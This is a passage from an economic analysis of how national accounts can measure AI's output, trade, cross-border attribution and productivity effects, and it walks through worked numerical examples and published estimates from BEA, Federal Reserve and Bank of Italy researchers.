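An account that treats the AI sector as an island counts labour as an import, because the workers live in the human economy. It therefore subtracts an engineer's pay as a cost, whereas BEA's kind of account includes that pay in the sector's value added.

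To measure compute, Korinek and McKelvey begin with projections of the electricity that American AI data centres use. Suppose a chip draws 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the power for cooling and other equipment. One million kilowatt-hours would then supply 800,000 chip-hours. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, that compute is worth $1.6 million.

The estimate depends heavily on which chips the electricity powers. If a newer type draws 2 kilowatts and rents for $5 an hour, the same gigawatt-hour of electricity gives 500,000 chip-hours worth $2.5 million. The paper therefore uses Epoch AI's data on the mix of chips in large computing clusters, along with each type's power rating, then applies rental prices that Korinek and McKelvey collected.

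By this method, spending on AI compute rose from $36.9 billion in 2023 to $219.2 billion in 2025. These figures are imputed, which means that companies that own their chips are treated as if they paid rent for them. Physical output grew faster, from the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips to 10.7 million.

As a check, the paper makes a separate estimate from worldwide chip sales. Korinek and McKelvey consider the two consistent once they allow for the difference in geography. But the worldwide estimate grew 291 percent in 2024, against 145 percent for the American one. If both are right, the American share of global spending must have fallen by more than a third that year. A simpler explanation would be that the sales data leave out some older chips, which would make the early stock too small and its growth too fast. The growth rates for 2025, 166 and 142 percent, are much easier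 to reconcile.

### The total for 2025

Assuming an equal split of compute between training and inference gives $109.6 billion for each. The paper then estimates sales of AI services by multiplying the inference figure by 1.5, a mark-up based on Epoch AI's data on companies' gross margins. The added 50% represents the return on the models and on the software that delivers them to users.

| Component, 2025 | How the paper estimates it | Amount |
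|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Half of $219.2 billion | +$109.58 billion |
| AI services | The other half × 1.5 | +$164.38 billion |
| Data-centre labour | Constant staffing for a given amount of rack space | −$0.38 billion |
| Electricity | Power use × industrial prices | −$11.90 billion |
| Labour in AI services | 10% of spending on inference | −$10.96 billion |
| AI GDP | | $250.72 billion |

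Korinek and McKelvey compare the total to the revenue of American passenger airlines. The total equals about 0.8 percent of American GDP, which was a little over $30 trillion in 2025.

The equal split is the assumption with the least evidence behind it, but it turns out not to matter very much. A dollar of training adds a dollar to the total. A dollar of inference adds $1.50 in services and subtracts 10 cents of labour, for a net $1.40. Moving a dollar from training to inference therefore raises AI GDP by only 40 cents. If training took 30 percent of compute instead of 50, the sum would be:

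65.75 + 230.13 − 0.38 − 11.90 − 15.34 = $268.3 billion

This is 7 percent more than the original figure. The other assumptions can be tested in the same way, changing one at a time:

| Assumption | AI GDP, 2025 |
|---|---|
| As in the paper | $250.7 billion |
| Training takes 30% of compute | $268.3 billion |
| Training takes 70% of compute | $233.2 billion |
| Services sell for 1.2 times the cost of inference | $217.8 billion |
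| Services sell for twice the cost of inference | $305.5 billion |
| Chip rental prices are 25% higher | $316.5 billion |

Chip rental prices deserve the most attention because nearly every component of the paper's AI GDP estimate is a multiple of compute spending. The paper uses the lowest contract price available for each type of chip, on the grounds that large buyers sign long private contracts. If the companies actually pay more, the estimate is too low by nearly the same percentage.

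The $164 billion for services is an estimate, not reported revenue, and it includes free use at the same mark-up as paid services. If a fifth of inference served free users, the compute for that use would cost $21.9 billion, and the estimate would include $32.9 billion of sales that never took place. Valuing free use at cost would reduce the total by about $11 billion. A statistical agency could also compare the $164 billion with providers' actual sales. A large gap would point to free use, AI that companies run for themselves, or a mark-up that is too high.

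AI GDP is a gross figure, meaning it does not subtract depreciation. This matters more in the AI sector than elsewhere because the rental value of chips makes up most of the sector's output. If, as an illustrative guess, depreciation of chips and buildings equaled two thirds of compute spending, the net figure would be about $105 billion, before subtracting any depreciation of the models.

### Why $31 trillion is not a share of the economy

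Korinek and McKelvey also calculate real AI GDP, a volume measure. In 2023 dollars, it rises from $41.9 billion in 2023 to $1,132 billion in 2024 and $31,213 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is larger than total US GDP in 2023, about $28 trillion.

A smaller example shows how this can happen. A town has a GDP of $50 million in both 2023 and 2025. In 2023 it buys a million units of AI work at $1 each, for $1 million. By 2025 the price has fallen to 2 cents, and it buys 100 million units for $2 million. AI's share of spending has risen from 2 to 4 percent. But at 2023 prices, the work done in 2025 is worth $100 million, twice the town's GDP, even though the town could not have afforded that many units at $1 each.

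The $31 trillion has the same flaw as a measure of size. It values the AI services of 2025 at roughly 2023 prices, even though the paper's deflator for inference falls 94 percent a year. The level also depends entirely on which year's prices are used. The index of real AI GDP rises from 100 in 2023 to 74,445 in 2025. In 2025 dollars, the same index implies an AI GDP of $250.7 billion in 2025 and only about $340 million in 2023, when the sector's output at that year's prices was $41.9 billion. Neither version measures AI's share of the economy. To calculate that share, statisticians have to divide AI GDP by total GDP for the same year, both in current dollars, which gives the 0.8 percent above.

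The growth rate can in principle measure how fast the volume of AI output is rising, but it is sensitive to errors, mainly because of the deflator and also because inputs are subtracted from output. The paper's growth rates imply that everything the island produced in 2024 would have been worth about $17 billion at 2025 prices. If electricity prices and pay stayed the same, the inputs would still have cost about $11 billion, leaving $6 billion. An error of 10 percent in the inputs would change that remainder by more than a sixth. The averaging in the Fisher index reduces the effect, but one of the two indexes it averages still depends on this small remainder.

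The equal split matters more here too, because inference volume grew much faster than training volume. With a 30 percent share for training, AI production would have grown almost 30-fold in 2025 instead of 24-fold.

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the measured improvement would add at most 4 percentage points to real American GDP growth in 2025, even if all of it reached final products. They present AI GDP as an early signal of the sector's capacity, and the $250.7 billion figure could already serve that purpose. The $31 trillion figure would probably mislead most people who saw it without the explanation.

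### Asking the firms that use AI

Both kinds of account need better data, and business surveys are the obvious place to start because they already reach many firms. The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 American businesses every two weeks, rotating through a panel of 1.2 million (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*).

Willison's chart of the results also shows how easily a change in wording can break such a series. In September 2025, about 13 percent of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI to produce goods or services. In November the bureau broadened the question to cover any business function, and by October 2026 the figure was 40.7 percent. AI use did increase, since the new series rises steadily from its start in February, but no one can tell how much of the jump between the two series came from the wording.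 If the bureau now has to ask about "super intelligence", some firms may answer differently again. Agencies can guard against such breaks by putting the old and new questions to separate random groups for a few months.

Most surveys record only whether a firm uses AI, which is a bigger problem for an account in dollars. A firm with one $20 subscription is counted the same as a firm that spends $60,000 on agents. The ONS found that 18 percent of British businesses with ten or more employees used large language models in June 2026, but cautions that this is an imperfect guide to how intensively they use AI. It has since added questions on the extent of use and the share of employees who use AI. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) also covers spending on AI.

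Survey questions about AI spending will still produce poor answers where sellers bundle AI with other products, such as office suites. Surveys would do better to ask for spending on AI services that have their own invoice or usage charge, and to ask separately whether other software includes AI. The reported spending would be a lower limit, which is more useful than a total that mixes measured amounts with guesses.

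### Asking the firms that sell it

Providers have much better records. They know how many tokens each customer used, what the customer paid, and how much compute went to training, paying users and free users. Brookings proposes a "Generative AI Intensity Index", which would combine surveys with providers' usage records to track adoption by sector and region. It also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to lead in developing standards for usage data. Without such standards, one provider might count the tokens an agent reads from memory while another leaves them out, and the total would mean very little.

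The index is the short-term part of the plan. In the longer term, Brookings proposes reforming the national and satellite accounts to separately show AI capital, AI services, shifts in labour and households' use of time. An interagency task force would coordinate the work, and BEA and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would build the results into their regular products.

Usage records don't cover open models that firms run on their own servers. They may also identify the wrong customer. If an accounting-software company buys tokens and resells them inside its product, the provider's records list the software company as the customer, even though accountants use the product. The agency would need a second form for resellers, or a survey of their customers.

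Tax records can fill some of these gaps because nearly every company has to file a return. Statisticians can use them to check a specialist provider's total sales, wages and profits, but they are much less useful for a cloud company, whose return doesn't separate AI from data storage. Invoices for value added tax could in principle link buyers to sellers, but only in countries where the tax authority collects individual invoices, and even there an invoice may describe the purchase only as "cloud services".

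Shipments of AI chips provide a check that doesn't depend on what providers choose to report. If shipments double and reported compute stays flat, the chips may be idle for lack of electricity, running in another country, or missing from a provider's report. The agency can't measure output from shipments alone, because it also needs to know where the chips are, how many hours they run and when their owners retire them.

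The Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) identifies at least six difficulties in measuring AI's economic impact. An agency could improve the accounts without solving them all. If the largest providers reported revenue by type of customer and compute by purpose on a short quarterly form, those data would replace the assumed split and mark-up in Korinek and McKelvey's calculation. The form would also require far fewer respondents than a survey of 200,000 businesses.

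### Confidentiality and cost

With so few providers, the data would be easy to collect but hard to publish without revealing individual companies' sales. If two companies sell nearly all the AI services in a category and the agency reports total sales of $50 billion, a company that sold $30 billion can work out that its competitor sold about $20 billion. Agencies normally withhold such figures or merge them with a larger category, which would hide AI again. They could instead publish growth rates or broad ranges, or ask the companies for permission to release the total. Delaying publication by a year would also reduce the commercial value of the information, but it would make the account less useful because the sector changes so quickly.

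Usage records can also expose confidential information, because an agent's prompts can contain medical notes or trade secrets. Statisticians don't need the prompts, so providers could classify customers and add up tokens and payments on their own systems, then send only the totals. The agency would need the right to audit the calculation, since a provider might otherwise change its method without telling anyone.

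Money for an AI account has to come from budgets that also pay for inflation and employment figures. The Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, supports the efforts of the Office for National Statistics (ONS) to make its core statistics reliable again, but warns that concentrating on past failures could leave it unprepared for AI. The two aims conflict because the AI account will be built from the same surveys and supply and use tables that the ONS is trying to repair.

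A satellite account also needs funding every year, long after its first release. BEA's digital economy account, the one most similar to an account for AI, was last updated in December 2023, and its estimates end with 2022, the year ChatGPT was launched.

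## Assigning AI output to countries

An AI account for one country has to leave out AI output that belongs to another. Under the SNA, output generally belongs to the country where the institutional unit that produces it is resident. A company is resident where it does business over the long term, normally for at least a year, regardless of who owns it. An American company's subsidiary in Dublin therefore produces Irish output.

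The rule is hard to apply to AI agents because up to four countries can have some claim to their work. The chips that run the model may be in one country, the company that owns the model in a second, the deployer in a third, and the deployer's customers in a fourth.

### The tax-preparation firm buys abroad

If the tax-preparation firm buys its $60,000 of agent services from a foreign provider instead of a domestic one, the fee is an import, and domestic GDP from the activity falls from $1,000,000 to $940,000. The remaining $60,000 is counted in other countries' GDP. The firm's own accounts look the same in both cases.

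The $940,000 counts toward the GDP of the deployer's country because the firm and its other suppliers are resident there. The customers' location doesn't affect this figure. If they were all abroad, the $1,000,000 they spend would count as exports instead of consumption, and the GDP figure would still be $940,000. The customers' country would record $1,000,000 of consumption and $1,000,000 of imports, which cancel out in its GDP.

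The provider's structure matters much more. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Compilation Guidance for Cloud Computing* includes a case in which a foreign company serves customers through a local subsidiary with its own data centre. The customers pay a company in their own country, so with this structure GDP from the tax firm's activity would return to $1,000,000. In that case, 40 percent of the payments go to the foreign parent as dividends, which would be $24,000 for the tax firm's agents. These dividends don't affect GDP, but they reduce gross national income (GNI), which is GDP plus income received from abroad minus income paid abroad, so GNI from the activity would be $976,000.

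The subsidiary might also pay its parent to use the model. If it paid half its revenue, the $30,000 fee would count as an import and GDP would be $970,000. The group sets this fee itself, often with tax in mind.

### Chips in one country, head office in another

The working group's hardest case involves three countries. Customers in country A pay 100 to a head office in country C, which passes on 60 to a subsidiary in country B that runs the data centre. The group says statisticians should ideally record a service worth 100 from B to A, because the computing happens in B, and treat the 40 that stays in C as a dividend from B. The practical alternative is to record the actual payments, with C selling 100 to A and buying 60 from B.

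The table applies both methods to the firm's $60,000, assuming that the provider buys nothing from other companies.

| | Ideal method | Actual payments |
|---|---|---|
| GDP of the deployer's country | $940,000 | $940,000 |
| GDP of the data centre's country | $60,000 | $36,000 |
| GDP of the head office's country | $0 | $24,000 |
| GNI of the data centre's country | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| GNI of the head office's country | $24,000 | $24,000 |

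The choice of method moves $24,000 of GDP between countries but doesn't change any country's national income. The greater danger is that countries choose different methods. If B used the ideal method and C used actual payments, they would together report $84,000 of GDP from a $60,000 fee. If they swapped methods, they would together report only $36,000.

The working group recommends using actual payments because the location of data processing changes often, and even providers can't always determine it. But the company that sends the bill may have little to do with the service. Several billing centres in Luxembourg invoice for cloud services, although the companies that run them have their headquarters and cloud-related intellectual property elsewhere. A country that exports and imports nearly equal amounts of computer services, and has few data centres, is probably just handling invoices.

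Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP instead assigns output to the country where the chips are located, because it starts from the electricity that American data centres use. If an American laboratory moved its inference to Norway, AI GDP would fall by the full value of those services, even though the laboratory's profits might still be counted in American GDP.

### Imported chips

A company that spends $100 million on a data centre adds $100 million to investment. If $75 million of that goes on imported servers, statisticians also subtract $75 million of imports, so GDP rises by $25 million. The subtraction only cancels the part of the investment that other countries produced, so imports do not make the economy smaller.

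Imports account for a large part of AI hardware. According to the Federal Reserve's *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account, Accessible Data* (2026), the import share of high-tech equipment in the United States rose from around 70 percent in 2019 to almost 100 percent in 2025. Net of exports, the share rose from about 30 to 60 percent.

American companies design most AI chips, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of them, and companies in several countries, including Mexico, assemble the servers. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that the national accounts may miss some of the income American designers earn from hardware made abroad. If the United States imports a $100 server and $40 of the price pays for American chip design, the accounts should show $100 of imports and $40 of exports. Leaving out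 the export would make American GDP $40 too low.

A country that hosts AI chips can add more to its GDP by running them than by installing them. Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, estimate that a modern server rack costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building and cooling. The rack itself accounts for two thirds of that. If it is imported and everything else is domestic, installing it adds $1.5 million to GDP. Cloud companies quote annual rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million for such a rack, and running costs are about $0.2 million, so running it could add at least $6.4 million a year. This assumes constant use at quoted prices, which large customers rarely pay. If the customers are firms, some of this output replaces other work, as it did with the eight clerks.

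### Three estimates for the United States

Carpinelli and colleagues subtract the contribution of technology imports to GDP growth from that of investment in information-processing equipment and software. In the first quarter of 2025, this reduces the contribution from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The net contributions for the next two quarters are 0.6 and 0.2 points. They put the average at around 20 percent of GDP growth, although their quarterly figures imply about 15 percent.

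Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, add up software, data-centre buildings, power facilities and computers. Each category's contribution is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its annualised growth rate, so a category that makes up 1 percent of GDP and grows at a rate of 50 percent contributes 0.5 points. They then subtract net imports of computers and parts. The Federal Reserve's *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026) data file gives these figures for the first quarter of 2026:

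0.53 (software) + 0.03 (data centres) + 0.03 (power) + 0.59 (computers) − 0.45 (net imports) = 0.73

The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 percent that quarter, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), so these categories accounted for about a third of that growth.

The 0.73 figure is probably too high as a measure of AI, for two reasons. It includes all software, from chatbots to payroll programs. Soto and colleagues also reduce the import figure to allow for computers that households buy, using the share of capital goods in total trade in capital and consumer goods. If that share were 60 percent, a full import effect of 0.75 points would shrink to 0.45. But households don't buy the servers used in data centres, so the reduction seems too large for this category.

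The table compares the two methods, in percentage points of annualised growth. The last column removes software from the Federal Reserve figures.

| Quarter | Bank of Italy economists | Federal Reserve note | Federal Reserve note without software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 2025 Q2 | 0.6 | 1.01 | 0.42 |
| 2025 Q3 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 2025 Q4 | | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 2026 Q1 | | 0.73 | 0.20 |

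Some of the movement between quarters may come from timing. If $10 billion of servers arrive in March and their owner installs them in April, GDP is unaffected in both months because statisticians count the servers as inventories in between. A calculation that includes only investment and imports shows a $10 billion loss in the first quarter and an equal gain in the second. Annual averages are less affected by such timing differences.

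Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates how much larger the data-centre boom has made the American economy. The estimate starts with spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment above its 2015–2022 trend, which reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Furman assumes that 75 percent of this extra spending goes to imports, which leaves about 0.3 percent of GDP. Furman then uses the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to simulate how the rest of the economy responds. The extra demand raises output, for example, but also raises interest rates, which discourages house building. The result is still about 0.3 percent of GDP, or 0.6 percent if the simulation includes the stock-market boom.

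Furman's 0.3 percent refers to the level of GDP, while the Federal Reserve note's 0.73 points refers to growth in a single quarter at an annual rate, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Over one quarter, 0.73 points adds about 0.18 percent to the level. The note's contributions for the five quarters in the table add up to 2.80 points, or 0.70 percent of GDP after dividing by four. Without software, which Furman leaves out, they add up to 1.05 points, or 0.26 percent of GDP.

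That is very close to Furman's result, but partly by chance, since the periods differ and only Furman subtracts a trend and allows for interest rates. Still, most of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in units and in the treatment of software. Furman's is the right kind of estimate for a finance ministry that wants to know what would happen if the boom ended, because the other two only describe which categories grew.

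Ignoring imports changes the answer far more. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's earlier calculation that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025. Furman did not subtract imports, and he cautioned that the economy would probably have grown without the boom.

None of the three estimates covers what AI produces once the data centres are running. Carpinelli and colleagues also total the value added in three technology industries, which includes the sale of computing services. This gives 0.5 and 0.7 points for the first two quarters of 2025, compared with 0.3 and 0.6 from investment, but much of these industries' output is unrelated to AI.

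### Ireland's 26 percent

The chips that run an AI model have a physical location, but a company can move ownership of the model to another country by signing a contract. Such transfers can greatly distort GDP. Ireland's GDP rose by 26 percent in 2015, a figure that a Dublin economist quoted by Tebrake (2026) in *2025 SNA / BPM7* called "Alice in Wonderland economics". It rose mainly because multinationals had moved intellectual property to Irish subsidiaries. The income from that property then counted as Irish output, even when factories in other countries made the goods.

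An AI provider could raise a country's GDP by transferring ownership of its model there. Suppose a provider earns $10 billion a year from customers around the world and pays $4 billion to data centres. The remaining $6 billion is value added in the country of the subsidiary that owns the model and sells access to it. If the provider moves the model to a subsidiary in a country with a GDP of $300 billion, that country's GDP rises by 2 percent, even if it gains no chips or engineers.

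GNI removes most of this increase but not all of it. If the model loses $2 billion of its value each year, the subsidiary's profit is $4 billion, and GNI subtracts that as income of the foreign parent. The $2 billion of depreciation stays in GNI, because GNI is a gross measure. Ireland therefore adopted modified GNI, also written GNI\*. The Central Statistics Office (CSO), in *GNI\*, and De-Globalised Results*, calculates it for 2025 as follows:

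| | 2025 |
|---|---|
| GDP | €602.4 billion |
| GNI | €430.0 billion |
| Depreciation on imported R&D services and traded intellectual property | −€69.4 billion |
| Income of companies that moved their headquarters to Ireland | −€16.3 billion |
| Depreciation on leased aircraft | −€10.3 billion |
| Modified GNI | €334.0 billion |

Modified GNI was thus only 55.4 percent of GDP. It also grew more slowly, by 4.7 percent after inflation compared with 8.0 percent for GDP, according to the CSO's *Annual National Accounts Results for Year 2025 (ANA 2025)*. Irish GDP remains erratic. It fell 7.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and rose 10 percent in the second, according to Alliance News' *Ireland quarterly economic growth upwardly revised* (2026).

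Other countries should adapt the Irish measure before using it. It removes depreciation on intellectual property and leased aircraft but not on servers, which lose their value quickly and often have foreign owners. Net national income would better suit a country that hosts many foreign-owned data centres, because it subtracts all depreciation. The CSO also describes it as internationally comparable. If a country's GDP jumps while its net national income, employment and electricity use don't, statisticians should check whether a multinational has moved a model there.

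### What the new manuals change

Balance-of-payments statistics record a country's transactions with the rest of the world. Their new international manual, BPM7, came out in a pre-edited version in March 2025, along with the 2025 SNA. Both keep the residence rule, so neither would have prevented Ireland's jump.

The two manuals do make such cases easier to spot. They share chapters on globalisation and digitalisation, and the IMF's *Annex 13. Changes from BPM6* lists an internationally agreed definition of special purpose entities. These are foreign-controlled legal entities with few or no staff and little physical production where they are registered. Countries can also publish separate figures for foreign-controlled companies. A government could then see how much of its country's AI output came from a subsidiary that owns a model and employs nobody, although headline GDP would still include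 that output.

Trade statistics record the tax firm's $60,000 as an import of computer services, the same category as ordinary cloud storage. Carpinelli and colleagues report that American exports of computer services reached an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025, up 11 percent in a year. The figure does not separate AI from other computer services. BPM7 adds some top-level service categories to match the international product classification more closely, but this won't isolate AI as long as that classification has no class for it.

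A country can rely heavily on foreign AI and still report low imports of computer services, because purchases from a provider's local subsidiary don't count as imports. Statisticians could ask large deployers which company bills them and which region they selected in their cloud settings. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts suggests using such settings, and notes that data-protection laws can also help locate the computing. For example, if Brazilian law requires a hospital to keep its records in Brazil, the computing probably happens there too. Statisticians can also compare trading partners' records. If the United States reports selling $5 billion of computer services to a country that reports buying $1 billion from it, the other $4 billion may have gone through a billing centre elsewhere.

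### Tracing the supply chain

Trade statistics show only the last border that a service crossed. Coyle and Poquiz want countries to expand multi-country input-output tables, which list what each industry in each country buys from every other. The OECD and the European Union already publish such tables. Statisticians use them to calculate how much of a final purchase each country produced:

Value added by country and industry = v × (I − A)⁻¹ × final sales

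Here v is each industry's value added per dollar of output, and A contains the inputs each industry buys per dollar of output. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The inverse adds up the inputs from every round of suppliers, including suppliers' suppliers.

Each dollar of the tax firm's sales requires 6 cents of agents from the head office's country, and each dollar of agents requires 60 cents of computing from the data centre's country. The calculation therefore assigns $940,000 of the households' $1,000,000 to the deployer's country, $36,000 to the data centre's country and $24,000 to the head office's country. A government could use the same method to estimate how much its banks or hospitals depend on foreign computing, even when they buy it as part of a domestic company's software.

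Any faults in the underlying data carry over into the tables, so agents billed from Luxembourg would appear to come from Luxembourg. Standard tables trace only intermediate inputs, and chips count as investment, so Taiwan, which makes many of the chips, gets no share of the $1,000,000. Coyle and Poquiz therefore also call for capital flow accounts, which would record which countries supply the equipment each industry uses.

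## Estimating AI's effect on productivity statistics

Statisticians use labour productivity and total factor productivity (TFP) to judge whether AI helps people produce more. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. TFP depends on which inputs statisticians manage to measure.

### The growth-accounting equation

For an industry, growth accounting splits the growth in output like this:

Output growth = (capital share × capital growth) + (labour share × labour growth) + (intermediate share × growth in intermediate inputs) + TFP growth

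Each share is what the industry pays for that input, divided by the value of its output. All growth rates are for volumes. TFP growth is the remainder, so an error in any other term causes an error in TFP growth.

In the equation, agents billed by the token are intermediate inputs, while those on a long licence or the firm's own servers are capital. An agent that is free, or included in an office suite at no extra charge, isn't in any of the input terms, so statisticians count its contribution as TFP.

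For the whole economy, the intermediate term disappears, because domestic intermediate inputs are also some other firm's output:

GDP growth = capital contribution + labour contribution + TFP growth

BEA (2026) publishes these figures jointly with the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The table gives average annual contributions to American growth, in percentage points.

| | 1997–2021 | 2021–2024 |
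|---|---|---|
| Growth in value added | 2.28 | 2.68 |
| Capital | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| of which software | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| of which computers and communications equipment | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Labour | 0.51 | 1.13 |
| TFP | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Growth was faster after 2021 because the contribution of labour more than doubled, while TFP growth slowed slightly. We would expect the opposite if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, although the later period includes the recovery from the pandemic and ends before agents were in wide use.

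### One firm and the whole economy

When the tax-preparation firm replaced eight of its ten clerks with agents, its value added per worker rose 357 percent, from $70,000 to $320,000. Much of that increase does not reflect greater efficiency. Suppose the firm had instead paid an outside bookkeeping company $320,000, the same amount the eight clerks had cost, to do the same work. Its value added would have fallen to $380,000, or $190,000 for each of the two remaining clerks. Value added per worker would have risen 171 percent with no gain in efficiency.

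TFP is a better guide because it counts the purchased work as an input. If we treat the firm's original $300,000 surplus as the cost of its capital, and assume the capital hasn't changed, its inputs at the original prices fall from $1,000,000 to $740,000. Output is the same, so TFP rises by 35 percent (1,000 ÷ 740 = 1.35). If the provider had offered the agents as a free trial, statisticians would have counted only $680,000 of inputs and put the rise at 47 percent.

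The effect on the whole economy is much smaller. This example assumes a country with 1,000 workers and a GDP of $100 million, and a provider that needs no extra staff.

| | GDP | People working | GDP per worker | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | $100,000,000 | 1,000 | $100,000 | |
| The eight clerks stay out of work | $100,000,000 | 992 | $100,806 | +0.8% |
| The eight clerks find jobs that add $40,000 each | $100,320,000 | 1,000 | $100,320 | +0.3% |

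Labour productivity rises more in the case where the country produces less, so a jump in output per hour is not always good news. Statisticians should read it together with GDP and total hours.

BEA adds up TFP similarly, weighting each industry's TFP growth by the industry's output relative to GDP. The tax firm's sales are 1 percent of this country's GDP, so a 35 percent gain adds only about 0.3 percent to the total.

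The official American measure of labour productivity also leaves out some users of agents. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) explains that the business sector excludes general government, non-profit institutions and households, and made up about 77 percent of GDP in 2025. If agents halve a government agency's cost of deciding benefit claims, measured business productivity doesn't change.

### How deflator errors cancel

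Suppose that a year after the switch, the provider makes its agents twice as good and keeps the fee at $60,000. With the better agents, the tax firm prepares 5 percent more returns using the same clerks and other inputs. A correct deflator for agents would fall by half, but the statisticians' deflator stays flat. These are the second year's figures at the first year's prices:

| | Correct deflator | Deflator that misses the improvement |
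|---|---|---|
| Provider's value added | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| Tax firm's value added | $630,000 | $690,000 |
| Other suppliers' value added | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| GDP from the activity | $1,050,000 | $1,050,000 |

The flat deflator understates the provider's output and the tax firm's purchases, each by $60,000, so it overstates the tax firm's value added by the same amount. GDP is right in both columns, but with the flat deflator the tax firm seems to have produced the entire gain.

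The errors don't cancel when the agents are sold for final use. If households buy them for their own use, no firm's inputs are understated, and GDP is $60,000 too low. The same is true of exports. If a firm records the agents as investment, GDP is also too low, and so is the capital stock in later years, which makes later TFP growth look too high.

Imports have the opposite effect. If the tax firm buys its agents from abroad, statisticians subtract $60,000 of imports when they should subtract $120,000, so GDP is $60,000 too high. A country that uses a lot of foreign AI could therefore overstate its growth.

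Even for domestic sales between firms, the cancellation holds only if statisticians measure the user's output correctly. If the better agents found more deductions for each client and the price index for tax preparation did not reflect the improvement, GDP would not include the gain.

Computers show how much the deflator matters for an individual industry's measured productivity. According to BEA, the computer and electronics industry produced over a quarter of American TFP growth between 1997 and 2024, with only about 1.5 percent of value added. Its measured contribution was that large only because its price indexes recorded at least part of the improvement in computers. AI services have no such index yet, so more of their improvement will appear as TFP growth among the firms that buy them.

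### What BEA found in 2022 and 2023

*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compares industries that use a lot of AI with the rest. It classifies a sector as AI-intensive if the share of its companies using AI, taken from Census Bureau surveys, was in the top quarter in 2022. The AI-intensive sectors were information, real estate and rental, professional services, company management, and education.

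This is a weak measure of intensity because a company counted as a user even if it had only tested AI. In 2022, only 5.2 percent of companies reported any use, while 24.6 percent didn't know. The surveys also covered only 19 broad sectors, so the study gave each of its 61 industries the rating of the broader sector.

The study used a difference-in-differences model, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. It found that after 2021, TFP in AI-intensive industries grew about 2.1 percentage points a year faster than the model predicted from earlier trends and the other industries. For labour productivity the figure was 1.3 points, with weaker statistical support. The paper's averages show where these estimates come from:

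| Average growth, percent a year | 1998–2021 | 2022–2023 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, AI-intensive industries | 0.75 | 2.01 | +1.26 |
| TFP, other industries | 0.47 | −0.41 | −0.88 |
| Labour productivity, AI-intensive industries | 2.91 | 2.99 | +0.08 |
| Labour productivity, other industries | 1.24 | 0.02 | −1.22 |

Labour productivity in the AI-intensive industries hardly accelerated. Nearly all of the 1.3 points comes from a slowdown in the other industries, as does about 40 percent of the TFP result. To attribute these results to AI, we have to assume that the AI-intensive industries would have slowed just as much without it. That is hard to believe for 2022 and 2023, when energy prices, interest rates and the end of the pandemic affected software publishers and warehouses very differently.

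The result also depends on the year used to rank the sectors. When Highfill and Samuels ranked them by AI use in 2018, the TFP estimate fell by more than half, to 0.9 points, and was no longer statistically significant. Only one sector in the top quarter differed between the two rankings, with finance included in 2018 and education in 2022. Because the estimate is so sensitive to a single sector, it is weak evidence of AI's effect. The finding that AI-intensive industries saved on labour held under both rankings.

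BEA's update in April 2026 extended the industry data to 2024. Nine of the 11 AI-intensive industries had faster TFP growth than the economy as a whole between 2021 and 2024, but BEA does not claim that AI caused the difference. One of them is real estate, where the figures may reflect inconsistent price data for owner-occupied homes.

### Costs and prices

A companion paper, Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, turns the equation around to explain prices:

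Growth in output price = share-weighted growth in input prices − TFP growth

A firm that can charge less while its input prices are flat must have become more efficient. Output prices in AI-intensive industries rose about 2.3 percent a year in 2022 and 2023, compared with 5.6 percent elsewhere. The model's estimate of the difference, after allowing for earlier trends, is about 2 percentage points a year. Labour's share of costs also fell more in the AI-intensive industries.

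The price result still holds with the 2018 ranking, so it is more robust than the TFP result. But it isn't independent evidence of a productivity gain, because both papers use the same accounts and TFP growth appears in both equations. Inflation in those two years was also unusually uneven across industries.

BEA's later work has not settled the matter. *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, by Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, found that output after 2020 grew faster in state-level industries where workers reported more frequent AI use in 2025 and 2026. It did not find this pattern using employers' reports of AI use. Output started to diverge before ChatGPT was widely known, so growing industries may adopt AI sooner.

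### The official figures so far

American labour productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the preliminary BLS release reported in Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output rose 3.7 percent and hours 0.1 percent. Productivity was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. Workers' share of output was 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

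Productivity growth in a single quarter is very weak evidence of AI's effect. BLS reported annualised business-sector productivity growth of −1.0 percent for the first quarter of 2025 and 5.2 percent for the third. It has also already revised its figure for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. In March, it cut its estimates of hours worked for much of 2024 and 2025 but left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity. Quarterly swings and revisions like these could easily hide an AI effect of a few tenths of a percentage point.

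Longer averages are more useful. Productivity has grown 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. The long-run average since 1947 is 2.1 percent, so growth has returned to normal after a poor decade. The period of faster growth also includes three years before ChatGPT existed.
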